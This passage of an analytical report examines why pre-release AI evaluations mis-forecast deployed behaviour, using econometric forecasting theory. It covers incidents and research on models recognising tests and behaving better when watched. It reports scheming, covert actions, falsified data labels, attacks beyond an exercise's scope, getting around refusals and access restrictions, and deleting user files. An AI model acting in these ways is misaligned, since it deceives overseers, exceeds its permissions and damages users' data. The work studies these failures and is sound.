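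*Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone* (2026) similarly argues that usage data such as clicks, retention and completed tasks can show that a product achieves the deployer's goals without showing that it serves the user's, such as being able to check an answer. The paper still proposes standardizing the useful parts of what companies already do. For GPT-4o, the A/B test conversations may well have contained evidence of sycophancy, and OpenAI could have run a sycophancy grader on replies from both versions before the full release.

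The programmer Simon Willison (2025) thinks OpenAI's biggest miss was trusting automated evaluations and A/B tests over its human testers. OpenAI agrees that it made the wrong call and has committed to blocking launches on qualitative signals even when the metrics look good. But a single episode can't show how well testers' unease predicts trouble. OpenAI had made five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year, and it doesn't say in its account how often testers felt uneasy about versions that turned out fine. If they felt uneasy about most versions, their unease would have done little to identify the bad one.

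### The goblin metaphors

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a more trivial habit that is better documented statistically. The company's models came to mention goblins, gremlins and other creatures in their metaphors. After the release of GPT-5.1 in November 2025, the use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% and that of "gremlin" by 52%. OpenAI looked for verbal tics because users had complained that the model was overfamiliar, not because a test score had fallen. A safety researcher who had seen a few mentions of goblins asked for the words to be included in the check.

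Goblin mentions increased further with GPT-5.4, and this time OpenAI found the source. ChatGPT offered a "Nerdy" personality, which accounted for 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of goblin mentions. Nerdy responses therefore averaged about 78 times as many mentions as other ChatGPT responses. The reward signal for this personality had favored outputs with creature words in 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI examined. During training, mentions also rose by nearly the same proportion in samples without the Nerdy instructions, so OpenAI concluded that the habit had spread beyond that personality to the model as a whole.

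OpenAI retired the personality in mid-March 2026, and GPT-5.4 then mentioned the creatures less often. GPT-5.5 never offered the personality but mentioned them more often than GPT-5.4 did, because its training had begun before OpenAI found the cause. Employees noticed the habit as soon as they tested GPT-5.5 in Codex, and OpenAI added an instruction to Codex to suppress it.

At first, nobody measured this behavior. Once OpenAI was counting the words, the econometric reading became useful because it separates changes in the mix of responses from changes in the model itself. Retiring the personality changed the mix. If its users had moved to the ordinary style and nothing else had changed, total mentions would have fallen by about two thirds. The rise with GPT-5.5 came from the model itself, so a forecaster who took the fall in March as the new normal would have predicted too few mentions of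 goblins for GPT-5.5.

### Old instructions in Grok

In other cases the developer changed the product around the model. Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, replies to posts on the social network X. On July 8, 2025, it wrote antisemitic replies and praised Hitler, sometimes unprompted, and called itself "MechaHitler".

Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) quotes xAI's explanation that a code update accidentally reactivated discarded instructions at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on July 7. Under those instructions, Grok was to reflect the tone of the post it was answering and not be afraid of offending people who are politically correct. xAI noticed the bad replies the next morning and disabled the chatbot after the update had been live for 16 hours. It then experimented with the instructions to find the lines responsible.

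Engadget mentions no test results from before the update, so there is no published forecast to assess. Any earlier test would have measured Grok without the old instructions. The episode looks like a location shift, since the rate of extremist replies jumped and presumably would have stayed high until someone intervened. But the econometric theory is meant for forecasters who can't anticipate a shift, and xAI made this change itself. Running the updated chatbot on a sample of posts before release would probably have revealed the problem.

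A smaller fault soon afterwards was harder to foresee. When users asked the newly released Grok 4 for its surname, it searched the internet, and xAI found that the searches had picked up a viral meme about "MechaHitler" (company statement quoted in Willison, 2025). The earlier incident had changed the web pages that the new model read, and no test run before July 8 could have included those changes.

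### Three bugs in Anthropic's infrastructure

Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes faults that were less dramatic but lasted for weeks, partly because each affected only some traffic.

From August 5, 2025, some requests to Claude Sonnet 4 went by mistake to servers set up for much longer inputs. The error affected 0.8% of requests at first. On August 29, a routine change in how Anthropic distributed requests increased the share, which reached 16% in the worst hour on August 31. About 30% of Claude Code users had at least one message sent to the wrong servers. Follow-up messages tended to go to the same server as the first, so some people got poor answers repeatedly while others noticed nothing.

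A second bug, introduced on August 25, occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers or obvious syntax errors into code. Anthropic fixed it on September 2. The third bug was a fault in the software that prepares code for Google's AI chips. It sometimes removed the most probable next token (a word or word fragment) from Claude's options. Anthropic undid the change that triggered the fault on September 4 for Claude Haiku 3.5 and on September 12 for Claude Opus 3.

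Anthropic had run benchmarks and safety evaluations, made spot checks and tried changes on small groups first. Its evaluations missed the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes, and Anthropic acknowledges that it relied too heavily on noisy tests. Such tests could have detected little in early August. Even if every misrouted request had failed completely, the average success rate would have dropped by at most 0.8 percentage points, which is less than the standard error of about 1.3 points on a 1,000-question test with a score of around 80%.

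Users noticed the problem first and began reporting it in early August. Anthropic couldn't distinguish their reports from the usual complaints and didn't open an investigation until late in the month. Its privacy rules also restrict engineers' access to conversations, especially those that users have not submitted as feedback.

The econometric theory adds nothing to the ordinary engineering explanation of the routing and character bugs, but it helps explain the third bug. In December 2024 Anthropic added a workaround for a related fault, which also hid the deeper one. Engineers removed the workaround in August because they believed they had fixed the root cause, and the hidden fault began to affect users. Clements and Hendry's theory includes the same situation, in which two changes leave the average where it was because their effects cancel. A good past record then can't be used to predict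 what will happen when one of the changes is removed.

Anthropic's main remedy was to run quality evaluations continuously on its production systems. These tests can catch a routing error that would never occur on separate test servers, but they must still be sensitive enough to detect a small change.

### Claude Code in spring 2026

Half a year later, users complained that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had become worse. In *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, Anthropic again identifies three causes. Developers who used the same models directly through Anthropic's programming interface were unaffected, which is good evidence that the problem was in the product, not the models.

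The first cause was a change on March 4, when Anthropic lowered the default reasoning effort from high to medium because long periods of thinking could make the program appear frozen. Internal tests had shown that the medium setting slightly lowered intelligence and made waits much shorter for most tasks. Users complained, and Anthropic restored the higher setting on April 7. Anthropic had misjudged what users wanted, but as far as its account shows, the tests had predicted the model's behavior correctly.

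The second was a bug. A change on March 26 was meant to make Claude Code clear old reasoning once when a user returned to a session after more than an hour. Instead, it cleared old reasoning at every turn for the rest of the session, so Claude had less and less record of why it had made its earlier choices and became forgetful and repetitive. The change passed human and automated code reviews, several kinds of software test, and use by Anthropic's own staff. The bug appeared only in sessions that had been idle, and two unrelated experiments made it hard to reproduce. Anthropic took more than a week to find the cause and fixed the bug on April 10.

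On April 16, Anthropic made the third change, adding an instruction to keep text between tool calls to 25 words and final responses to 100 words unless a task needed more. Weeks of internal testing had shown no decline. During the investigation, Anthropic removed lines from the system prompt one at a time and ran a broader set of evaluations, one of which showed a 3% drop. The drop appeared for both Claude Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, which makes it less likely to be a chance result among many tests. Anthropic withdrew the instruction on April 20.

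InfoQ (2026) attributes the miss partly to an evaluation suite that was too narrow and partly to staff using different versions of the program than customers did. Using too few test tasks can also hide a decline. Suppose an agent completes 80% of tasks before a change and 77% after it. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, a developer would need about 2,900 independent tasks for each version. Giving both versions the same tasks reduces that number, but a developer who used only a few hundred could easily miss the decline.

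According to InfoQ, Stella Laurenzo, from outside Anthropic, analyzed 6,852 session files containing 234,760 tool calls. She found that Claude had moved from researching a problem first toward editing first, and that its reasoning had become shallower. Anthropic's account doesn't confirm every claim she made, but the symptoms it describes closely match the ones she found.

The three changes began on different dates and affected different users, so together they looked like a broad, inconsistent decline. Castle and colleagues expect the same of economic data, where a shift often looks gradual. Their theory helps explain why Anthropic was slow to recognize the problem. The causes were ordinary product changes made after the model's release, and a forecast for the original product did not cover them.

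### Long conversations and changing use

The weakening of ChatGPT's safeguards in long conversations most closely resembles the omitted-variable case in econometrics. In *Helping people when they need it most* (August 26, 2025), OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards work more reliably in short, common exchanges and that parts of the model's safety training may degrade as a conversation grows. For example, ChatGPT may correctly suggest a suicide hotline when a user first mentions suicidal intent, but after many messages give an answer that violates its safeguards.

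OpenAI wrote that it had learned this over time and was publishing the statement then because of "recent heartbreaking cases" of people using ChatGPT during acute crises. It did not give failure rates by conversation length or say when the problem began. Its tests before release had covered questions about suicide, and it reported that GPT-5 gave at least 25% fewer poor responses in mental health emergencies than GPT-4o. Such an average can improve while long conversations remain a problem.

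If long conversations became more common, the overall failure rate would rise, but a test of short conversations would keep giving the same result, as with the Hausa questions.

Some evidence suggests that use did change. In its account of the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI observed that people had started to use ChatGPT for deeply personal advice much more than they had a year earlier. But that concerns the purpose of conversations, not their length. Perhaps long conversations had always been common and nobody had tested them, in which case the problem was a gap in test coverage rather than a change in use. Telling which is true would require data on the share of long conversations over time, which OpenAI did not report.

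Safety can improve or decline as a conversation gets longer. The study of the cold-start gap found that agents became safer after completing ordinary tasks, whereas OpenAI describes safeguards that weaken over a long conversation. What happens in a conversation presumably matters more than its length.

OpenAI has since broadened its tests. For an October 2025 update, it worked with more than 170 mental health experts, created new evaluation sets, and compared the August and October versions of the model. The news site The Decoder reported that the new version was more than 95% reliable in longer, more challenging conversations. OpenAI later added tests that simulate extended conversations about mental health. In 2026 it tried giving summaries of safety-relevant context to GPT-5.5 Instant, and safe responses improved by 39% in cases of suicide and self-harm and by 52% in cases of harm to others.

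### A warning before GPT-5.6 deleted files

When OpenAI released GPT-5.6 on July 9, 2026, it warned in the system card that the model was more likely than GPT-5.5 to go beyond what the user intended, though it still did so rarely. OpenAI's simulation of coding work had also predicted more actions at severity level 3, which includes deleting data without permission.

In a separate test, OpenAI measured whether GPT-5.6 Sol could finish a task without overwriting a user's changes. OpenAI had tested and released earlier models with extra instructions to be careful, but it trained GPT-5.6 to do without them so that the model could work more independently. GPT-5.6 Sol scored slightly below GPT-5.5 on avoiding overwrites and matched it on a combined measure that also required completing the task.

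Users soon reported serious data losses. According to eWeek's *OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol Accused of Deleting Files, Production Data*, the developer Bruno Lemos said the model had mistakenly run destructive tests that cleared the tables of a live database. The investor Matt Shumer lost almost all the files on his Mac, and he acknowledged that he had given the agent full access to the computer.

By July 16, OpenAI had investigated "a handful of reports" of GPT-5.6 deleting user files. Thibault Sottiaux, who leads the Codex team, said this happened most often when the user had granted full access and was running Codex without automatic review or a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits what an agent can damage (quoted in Willison, 2026). In these cases, he said, the model tried to create a temporary directory by redefining *$HOME*, the variable that points to a user's personal folder, and deleted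 the real folder by mistake. The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 is deleting user files when given full access* reports that OpenAI called such deletions extremely rare and planned additional safeguards.

Sottiaux's explanation doesn't mention the dropped cautious instructions, so it doesn't support blaming the decision to drop them. There is also no evidence that OpenAI's forecast failed. OpenAI had predicted the right direction, and a handful of reports can't show whether the rate was higher than expected without the number of tasks. Incidents can occur even when the forecast of a rare event is perfect, since an action that occurs once in 100,000 tasks will occur about 100 times in ten million. OpenAI knew of the tendency and accepted it, so any criticism should concern that decision or the failure to find this particular combination of settings. The theory of location shifts isn't relevant to either.

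### Tests that predicted too much misbehavior

The opposite happened with the August 2026 update to GPT-5.6. Unacceptable replies about self-harm tripled in the adversarial test, but OpenAI saw no increase in its experiments with real users.

Chance is an unlikely explanation if the experiments were large. Williams and colleagues found that GPT-5.4 gave about four bad replies on self-harm per 100,000. At that rate, comparing about 200,000 replies per version would usually detect a tripling. Detecting a 20% rise would take more than ten million replies per version, so a modest increase could have gone unnoticed.

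If the rate in use stayed the same, the test-deployment gap changed by a factor of three, and a developer who relied on the old gap would have expected three times as much misbehavior as occurred. The econometric reading fits to that extent, but it doesn't explain why the gap changed. The new model may behave worse only with persistent adversarial users, who are rare in practice, and a stress test ought to detect that.

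People can also overestimate a model's misbehavior by misreading test results. GPT-5 gave the desired response in 27% of OpenAI's difficult test conversations about psychosis, mania and similar conditions before the October 2025 update, and in 92% afterwards. heise's *ChatGPT*, a news report on the update, applied these percentages to real conversations in which users showed signs of such problems. The same report says that about 0.01% of messages contain such signs. Even if the model had mishandled every one of them, the rate would have been about 10 per 100,000 messages.

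### Why incidents cannot show how often evaluations fail

The cases above are a biased sample, because people rarely write news stories or postmortems about models that behaved as their tests predicted.

Suppose developers make 1,000 forecasts, a fraction *f* of them fail badly, and a fraction *d* of those failures become public. The expected number of public cases is 1,000 × *f* × *d*. Ten public cases could mean that 2% of the forecasts failed badly and 50% of those failures became public, or that 20% failed badly and 5% of those became public. Estimating the failure rate from public cases therefore requires knowing how many forecasts developers made and how likely a failure is to become public.

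That likelihood depends on the kind of failure. People notice missing files, Thai characters in an English answer or a chatbot praising Hitler. They are much less likely to notice when a model states something as fact although its reasoning indicates otherwise. The simulation of GPT-5.4 greatly underestimated this behavior, and Williams and colleagues found the error by grading a large sample of conversations. Published cases also tend to involve faults whose cause engineers could find and fix, because the developer can then write a complete account. This probably makes changes after testing look more common than they are.

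Errors that overstate misbehavior are especially likely to go unreported. In the final forecasts for GPT-5.4, the simulation underestimated 12 of the 20 behaviors, overestimated seven, and matched one exactly at the published precision. None of the seven overestimates would have attracted attention as an incident, so a reader who knew only about incidents would conclude that evaluations nearly always understate misbehavior.

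Decisions not to release a model also remove evidence about whether tests predict deployed behavior. In September 2026, OpenAI canceled the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* (CBS News, 2026) reports that the model "didn't quite meet the bar". *OpenAI Cancels Release of GPT-6.1 Astra Because It 'Regressed' on Safety* (Pearl, 2026) reports that it had become worse at telling users honestly what it had done and at asking permission before acting. Nobody can find out whether the tests prevented real harm or exaggerated the problem without a release, and neither a prevented failure nor a false alarm will appear in a list of incidents.

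The developer also controls much of what the public learns. *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) describes cases that OpenAI voluntarily made public in September 2026. In one, models had uploaded data to public websites without asking the user, in October and again in January. OpenAI now lets any employee flag a suspected incident, and its safety and alignment teams decide how to handle it. The company should publish cases that are ready for disclosure within six business days, and those that need a minor investigation within 12. If the new procedure works, OpenAI may publish more incidents even if its models don't get worse.

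Case reports are much better evidence about causes. Anthropic showed that removing one instruction restored performance on a test, and its API was unaffected, which ruled out a general decline in its models. A single case can also refute a general rule. The GPT-4o update behaved badly despite good A/B results, so such results do not guarantee good behavior.

To measure how often forecasts fail, researchers need to fix a list of forecasts in advance and record the outcome of every one, including the unremarkable ones. Williams and colleagues come closest to this, and the results of their wider search of ChatGPT traffic are less alarming than the incidents. Across the GPT-5 series, they know of only one significant new kind of misaligned behavior, calculator hacking. That count depends on what qualifies as misaligned, since it excludes the increase in ChatGPT's mentions of goblins during the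 same months.

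## Models that recognize a test

In most of the cases so far, model behavior differed between testing and deployment because of users, products or developers. It can also differ because the model recognizes that its current input is part of a test, which is called evaluation awareness. If a model behaves better when it recognizes a test, the results will understate how often it misbehaves after release.

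### Recognizing a test, mentioning it and acting on it

A model may be able to tell a test from real use, may mention in its reasoning that it seems to be in a test, and may behave differently for that reason. These need not occur together. The *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) measures the ability to recognize a test, which it calls "prompted" awareness, partly by asking a model after a task whether the task came from an evaluation. It measures "unprompted" awareness by counting how often the model brings up testing on its own.

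Only a change in behavior biases a forecast. Suppose a model misbehaves at rate *m* in test cases it doesn't recognize and at rate *km* in those it does, and that it recognizes a share *a* of all cases. The measured test rate is then:

*x* = *m*[1 − *a*(1 − *k*)]

A model that recognizes 99% of its tests but behaves the same way in them has *k* = 1, so *x* = *m* and awareness causes no error. If *k* = 0, the model never misbehaves in a test it recognizes, so recognizing 5% of tests lowers the measured rate of misbehavior by 5%, and recognizing 90% lowers it by 90%. *k* can also be greater than 1, because a model may be careless when it recognizes that nothing real is at stake.

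*Alignment Verifiability in Large Language Models* (2026) distinguishes two ways a model's behavior can depend on test cues. Incidental dependence comes from fragile training, while strategic dependence means the model pursues different objectives in and out of tests. The difference matters when deciding how much to trust a model, but both kinds have the same effect on *x*.

### What GPT-5.2 could recognize

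Williams and colleagues collected GPT-5.2 transcripts from real ChatGPT conversations and from conventional tests, including mathematics questions, coding tasks and tests for scheming. A separate copy of GPT-5.2 classified each transcript as a test or a real conversation. It labeled 98.9% to 100% of the transcripts in each group of tests as tests, compared with 5.38% of the real conversations. It seemed to rely mostly on obvious formatting cues, such as exam-style questions or a request to produce a file named *solution.py*. The real conversations it mislabeled often involved users who were trying out the model's abilities or wanted help with schoolwork.

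The detector had the whole transcript and an explicit question to answer, so these figures show what GPT-5.2 can recognize, not what it noticed while working. To measure what it noticed, the team had a monitor read the model's reasoning. The model explicitly reasoned that it was in an evaluation in 1.20% and 26.80% of samples in the two groups of alignment tests, compared with 0.018% in production. Reasoning about grading or oversight more generally, which OpenAI calls metagaming, appeared in 62% to 76% of the alignment tests and 0.12% of production conversations. When the team replayed real conversations in a deployment simulation, all three measures stayed within a factor of 2.6 of their production values.

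Smaller open models are worse at recognizing tests. In *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026) had 37 of these models classify transcripts as tests or real conversations. They scored each model by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen test gets a higher "test" rating than a randomly chosen real conversation, where guessing gives 0.5. The best model reached 0.714, below a human baseline of 0.819, and 13 of the 37 did no better than chance. The team then varied format and purpose independently, so that some real requests looked like benchmark questions and some tests looked like casual chat. The best score fell to 0.622, and some models that had seemed able to spot tests now did no better than chance, which suggests that much of their apparent awareness had been a response to formatting.

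A model's statements about testing are also a poor guide to what it represents internally. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activations, on six open models. In each model, the probe separated test prompts from real chats moderately well, with an AUROC above 0.7 at the best layer. Yet a judge found no sign of awareness in at least 93.9% of each model's replies, and the probe's score hardly predicted which replies would show awareness. The probe may have picked up on differences in format, since the real and test prompts came from different datasets.

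Anthropic found a similar mismatch when it audited Claude Opus 4.6 with a tool that translates activations into text. According to the research digest *AI Safety at the Frontier: Paper Highlights of May and June*, the tool detected awareness of being tested in more than 5% of cases on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on seven of those ten the model never mentioned a test. The tool's false-alarm rate on real conversations was about 4%, so a rate just above 5% is weak evidence of awareness. Still, developers can't rule out that a model recognized a test just because its reasoning doesn't mention one.

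### Experiments that change the cue

Researchers can check whether recognition affects behavior by giving a model the same task with and without a sign that it is a test. *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment* (Chupilkin, 2026) did this with 20 models from 13 developers. Each model took the role of a national leader and rated its willingness to start a war from 0 to 100. The scenarios covered all 32 combinations of high and low values for five factors: probability of success, domestic support, civilian victims, military victims and economic cost. Each model rated each scenario ten times as written and ten times with the sentence "You are tested for alignment with human values" added at the start, for a total of 12,800 ratings.

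The sentence lowered the average rating from 20.7 to 7.3, a fall of 13.4 points (95% confidence interval 10.7 to 16.2). Ratings fell for all 20 models, but the size of the fall ranged from 5.4 points for Gemini 3.5 Flash to 26.8 for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, whose average dropped almost to zero. A forecaster therefore could not correct for the effect by adding the same number of points to every model's rating, and a correction estimated on one of these two Google models would have been badly wrong for the other.

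The cue also changed what the ratings depended on. Probability of success had the largest effect for 17 models without the cue, and civilian victims had the largest effect for 12 models with it. Chupilkin found that this happened mainly because success and domestic support mattered less. The evidence that civilian victims mattered more was inconclusive. The right correction would therefore depend on the mix of scenarios as well as the model.

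Few safety tests include such a blunt statement that the model is being tested. The sentence also specifies which values to display, so it may work partly as an instruction, and Chupilkin's design cannot separate the effects of "tested", "alignment" and "human values". The models were hand-picked, and there is no rate of decisions to start wars in deployment to compare the ratings with.

An experiment by Nayan and colleagues suggests that the effect may not be specific to tests. They gave 35 open models 200 harmful requests with different introductions. The models complied with 18.0% of the plain requests. Compliance fell to 13.2% when they were told that a grader would assess the answer, and to 12.2% when they were told that the situation was real. Perhaps any hint that the answer matters makes these models more careful. Only 21 of the 140 combinations of model and introduction had a statistically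 significant effect. In one of these, describing the situation as hypothetical raised Qwen2-7B's compliance by 30 percentage points. *The Hawthorne Effect in Reasoning Models* also reports that reasoning models sometimes comply more readily with harmful prompts when there seem to be no real consequences.

The evidence on more realistic tasks comes mostly from changing or comparing the models' reasoning. In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) trained OpenAI's o3 to reason about written rules against covert actions, such as secretly breaking rules or deliberately doing badly on a test. Across 26 evaluations unlike the training tasks, covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4%. But the models often reasoned that they were in an alignment test, and the team found causal evidence that this awareness reduced covert actions and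 that its absence increased them. They could not rule out that awareness produced part of the improvement. It would be hard for awareness to explain all of the improvement, because by the formula above, if the original model had recognized no tests, the trained model would have had to recognize about 97% of them and never act covertly in those.

Anthropic tried suppressing internal features associated with test awareness in Claude Sonnet 4.5. In the talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research says that when Anthropic suppressed a feature for fake or suspicious content, the model mentioned tests much less and misbehaved more. He thinks this is what one would expect if the feature made good behavior depend on recognizing the test. But the feature may also help the model notice harmful requests, in which case suppressing it would increase misbehavior outside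 tests too.

A simpler method is to compare replies that mention a test with replies that don't. Aranguri and Bloom did this in *Verbalized Eval Awareness Inflates Measured Safety*, published in May 2026 by the AI company Goodfire. According to the summary in *Tracing Eval Awareness Emergence Through Training of OLMo 3*, open models mentioned a test in about 3% to 6% of attempts and refused harmful requests 3 to 18 percentage points more often in those attempts. Even at the upper end of both ranges, this would raise the overall refusal rate by only about one point (6% of 18). That error is small for a model measured as complying with 30% of harmful requests, but a model measured at 1% could actually comply with about 2%.

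Such comparisons can also mislead because prompts that look like tests tend to be blatantly harmful, and models refuse those more often anyway. The OLMo analysis therefore compared different attempts at the same question. In that comparison, the effect of awareness on refusals varied widely during training, with a broad but noisy increase in the final stage.

The content of a model's remark about being tested also matters. *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal* (2026) distinguishes reasoning such as "the user is testing my ability to follow instructions" from reasoning about a test of the model's boundaries. Qwen3-32B complied with requests 24 to 46 percentage points more often after the first kind. A single rate of awareness combines both kinds, so it could stay the same while behavior changes.

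*Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) cites two studies that found weaker effects. In one, only five of 25 models had a compliance gap of more than 1%, and in the other, mentioning a test had limited effect on behavior. Together, the experiments show that test cues can change behavior substantially, but the size of the change varies so much between models and tasks that no general value of *k* is available.

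### GPT-6 Astra

In the coding tasks that OpenAI replayed, 9.6% of Astra's runs and 2.8% of GPT-5.6 Sol's showed evaluation awareness, compared with 0.76% of the original traffic. Several models produced the original traffic, so the difference between it and Astra's runs reflects both the simulation and the change of model.

Astra's advantage over GPT-5.6 Sol does not depend on these runs. Astra had 53% fewer serious flags on the full set of tasks, and about 57% fewer after excluding tasks in which either model had mentioned a test.

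A rough calculation also shows that verbalized awareness could not have lowered the measured misbehavior rates much. Suppose each model never misbehaved in the runs where it mentioned a test, but without that awareness would have misbehaved in them as often as in the other runs. Correcting for this raises Astra's rate from 0.063% to 0.069% and GPT-5.6 Sol's from 0.135% to 0.139%. Astra's rate would still be about half of its predecessor's. Neither the check nor the calculation covers awareness that the models did not put into words.

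Apollo Research concluded that Astra's low misbehavior rates in its tests were not substantial evidence about the model's alignment in either direction, because Astra often showed awareness of being evaluated and the testing period was short. At the second-highest reasoning setting, Astra mentioned being evaluated in 41.1% of samples, compared with 27.7% for GPT-5.5. At the highest setting, Astra's rate was 50.6%. In a simulated research task, Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, while GPT-5.6 Sol had done so in 36 of 100.

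Apollo's caution is reasonable, but it depends mainly on Astra recognizing tests without saying so. If the 50.6% rate applied to the labeling task, and Astra was honest in all those runs only because it recognized a test, its true falsification rate would be about 0.34% instead of 0.17%. That is still around a hundredth of GPT-5.6 Sol's rate. Test recognition could explain the whole difference only if Astra recognized nearly every run as a test, usually without mentioning it. Apollo could not check how often GPT-5.6 Sol noticed the test, because it had no access to that model's reasoning.

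In another outside test, awareness may have made Astra look worse. The UK AI Security Institute gave it simulated hacking challenges in which internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. Astra attacked targets outside the exercise in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions didn't mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 when they excluded it more explicitly. It often considered that the environment might be simulated, and sometimes identified real flaws in the simulation. The test overstates the danger if Astra attacks only when it correctly concludes that nothing is real. However, the institute notes that in earlier security incidents, other developers' models wrongly described parts of a real environment as simulated before exceeding their task. If Astra made the same mistake in deployment, it could attack real systems.

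### The Lucas critique

In 1976 the economist Robert Lucas argued that a relation estimated under one policy may not hold under another, because people adapt to the policy. Suppose unemployment has tended to be low in years of high inflation. A central bank that raises inflation to reduce unemployment may fail, because workers and firms come to expect the inflation and set wages and prices accordingly.

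Castle, Hendry and Martinez (2016), in *Policy Analysis, Forediction, and Forecast Failure*, show how a policy change can by itself make a forecast fail. In their simplified economy, a central bank uses the interest rate to influence demand and, through demand, inflation. Let *b* be the true effect of the interest rate on inflation and *b̂* the bank's estimate. If the bank changes the rate by δ, its forecast of inflation acquires an additional error of:

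(*b* − *b̂*)δ

While δ is zero, the mistake in *b̂*, however large, adds nothing to the forecast error. The bank may therefore have an excellent forecasting record and still be wrong about the effect of its next decision. Its forecasts will stay accurate when the policy changes only if the parameters of its model are invariant, meaning that the change does not alter them.

Applied to AI development, Lucas's argument concerns the relation between a behavior's rate in tests and its rate in deployment, and the policy is how developers train and test their models. Evaluation awareness resembles Lucas's mechanism because the behavior being measured depends on what the model has learned about testing. If developers start using a test for release decisions, publish its design and train later models on text that describes it, the relation estimated on earlier models may no longer hold.

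Economists have disputed how often the critique explains actual forecast failures. In *On Selecting Policy Analysis Models by Forecast Accuracy*, Hendry and Mizon (1999) reach what they call almost the opposite conclusion, that forecasts often fail for reasons unrelated to the policy under study, so a model that forecasts badly may still predict a policy's effects correctly. For example, a model of the tax system can show how much revenue a new tax rate will raise relative to the old one, even if a recession ruins its forecast of total revenue. Castle and colleagues compare this to the Apollo 13 mission, in which an exploding oxygen tank made NASA's forecast of the landing time wrong, but Newton's laws were still correct and NASA used them to bring the crew home.

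The same distinction applies to a model release. If the rate of harassment doubles after deployment because users ask for different things, the developer's forecast fails, but safety training may still have reduced the rate by as much as expected. Even if a test has forecast deployed behavior well in the past, training a model to score better on it may not produce the same improvement in use.

### Training toward the test

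The second danger is that training can lower a model's failure rate on the test more than its failure rate in deployment, even if the model never recognizes the test. Suppose that past models always failed the test 500 times as often as they misbehaved in deployment. One model fails the test 10% of the time and misbehaves in 20 of every 100,000 deployed replies. The developer then trains its successor on cases much like those in the test. The successor fails the test only 1% of the time, but only part of the improvement carries over to ordinary use, where it misbehaves in 10 of every 100,000 replies. The old ratio gives a forecast of 2, which is too low by a factor of five. The training halved the deployed rate, but it also changed the ratio that the developer was using to measure its success.

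Keeping test questions out of the training data, the usual protection, may not be enough. In *Models That Know How Evaluations Are Designed Score Safer*, Deckenbach, Puerto and colleagues (2026) trained three open models on about 106 million tokens of synthetic documents describing typical features of tests, such as ethical dilemmas, conflicting goals and placeholder text. On a test of agents, the rate of harmful actions fell from 39.7% to 2.8% for Nemotron, a 49-billion-parameter model, and from 37.0% to 8.8% for Qwen3. Both models remained safer on most of the tests when the team counted only responses that didn't mention being evaluated.

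The result is less clear for the third model, GLM 4.7 Flash. Its rate of harmful actions fell from 18.7% to 8.3%, but training on random web pages also lowered it to 8.0%. Nemotron also began to refuse more harmless requests that sounded suspicious (12.2%, up from 4.5%), so some of its improvement may have come from general caution. Without measurements from real use, nobody knows whether the models became safer everywhere or only on tests. If they became safer only on tests, a developer could accidentally create a gap between test results and real behavior, because ordinary training data includes research papers and online discussions about evaluation.

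Reinforcement learning, in which a model practices tasks and receives rewards for good results, may have a related effect. The open models OLMo 3 and OLMo 3.1 have the same training data, but OLMo 3.1 had about three more weeks of reinforcement learning. Aranguri and Bloom found that OLMo 3.1 mentioned tests nearly twice as often. The OLMo analysis then measured ten checkpoints from that stage on the same 444 safety prompts, and test awareness rose by a factor of about 1.5 on average. An earlier stage of training had lowered it sharply, so more training doesn't always increase awareness. OLMo's training also differs from that of leading commercial models.

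OpenAI tried to rule out training toward the test for GPT-6 Astra by building some of its evaluations after the model's training had ended. In one, an automated reviewer refuses an agent permission to run a command. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get around the refusal in 5% of runs, and Astra never did. In another, the agent meets a warning or an access restriction. GPT-5.6 Sol looked for a way around it in 64% of runs and Astra in 19%. Because Astra could not have trained on these tests, its lower rates are good evidence that its training carried over to new situations. Astra could still have recognized them as tests, because a new evaluation can resemble old ones in format and feel.

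### Why rising awareness makes the gap drift

If every model recognized the same share of tests and responded to them in the same way, awareness would be one more constant part of the test-deployment gap, and a developer could correct for it using earlier releases. By the formula for *x*, the gap is:

*g* = *g*₀ − log[1 − *a*(1 − *k*)]

Here *g*₀ is the gap that would exist without awareness. When *k* is below 1, the gap grows with *a*. Suppose that models misbehave a fifth as often in tests they recognize (*k* = 0.2), that *g*₀ never changes, and that each new model recognizes more tests than the last.

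| Model | Share of test cases recognized | Factor by which awareness lowers the test rate | Factor by which a forecast using the previous model's gap is too low |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10% | 1.09 | |
| B | 30% | 1.32 | 1.21 |
| C | 50% | 1.67 | 1.27 |
| D | 70% | 2.27 | 1.36 |

The developer measures the true gap after every release and uses it for the next forecast, but each forecast is still too low. This updating would have removed the error after a single location shift, but here the gap has moved again by the time the developer uses the new estimate. The errors also grow, even though awareness rises by the same 20 points each time, because the test rate comes mostly from unrecognized cases and there are fewer of them with each release.

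Published measurements suggest that awareness has been rising, though not steadily. *Where We Are on Evaluation Awareness* reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 mentioned being tested in 10% to 15% of behavioral audits, up from 1% to 3% for earlier models. Anthropic withheld the full results of one set of scenarios for Claude Haiku 4.5 because the model recognized them so often (system card, quoted in Willison 2025). The UK AI Security Institute then found that a preview of Claude Opus 4.5 brought up testing less than Sonnet 4.5 had, though both could tell tests from real use when asked. In June 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5 verbalized awareness significantly more than prior models. These figures come from different tests, so they don't form a single series. Apollo's more informative comparison, of GPT-5.5 and Astra at the same reasoning setting, shows an increase of about half.

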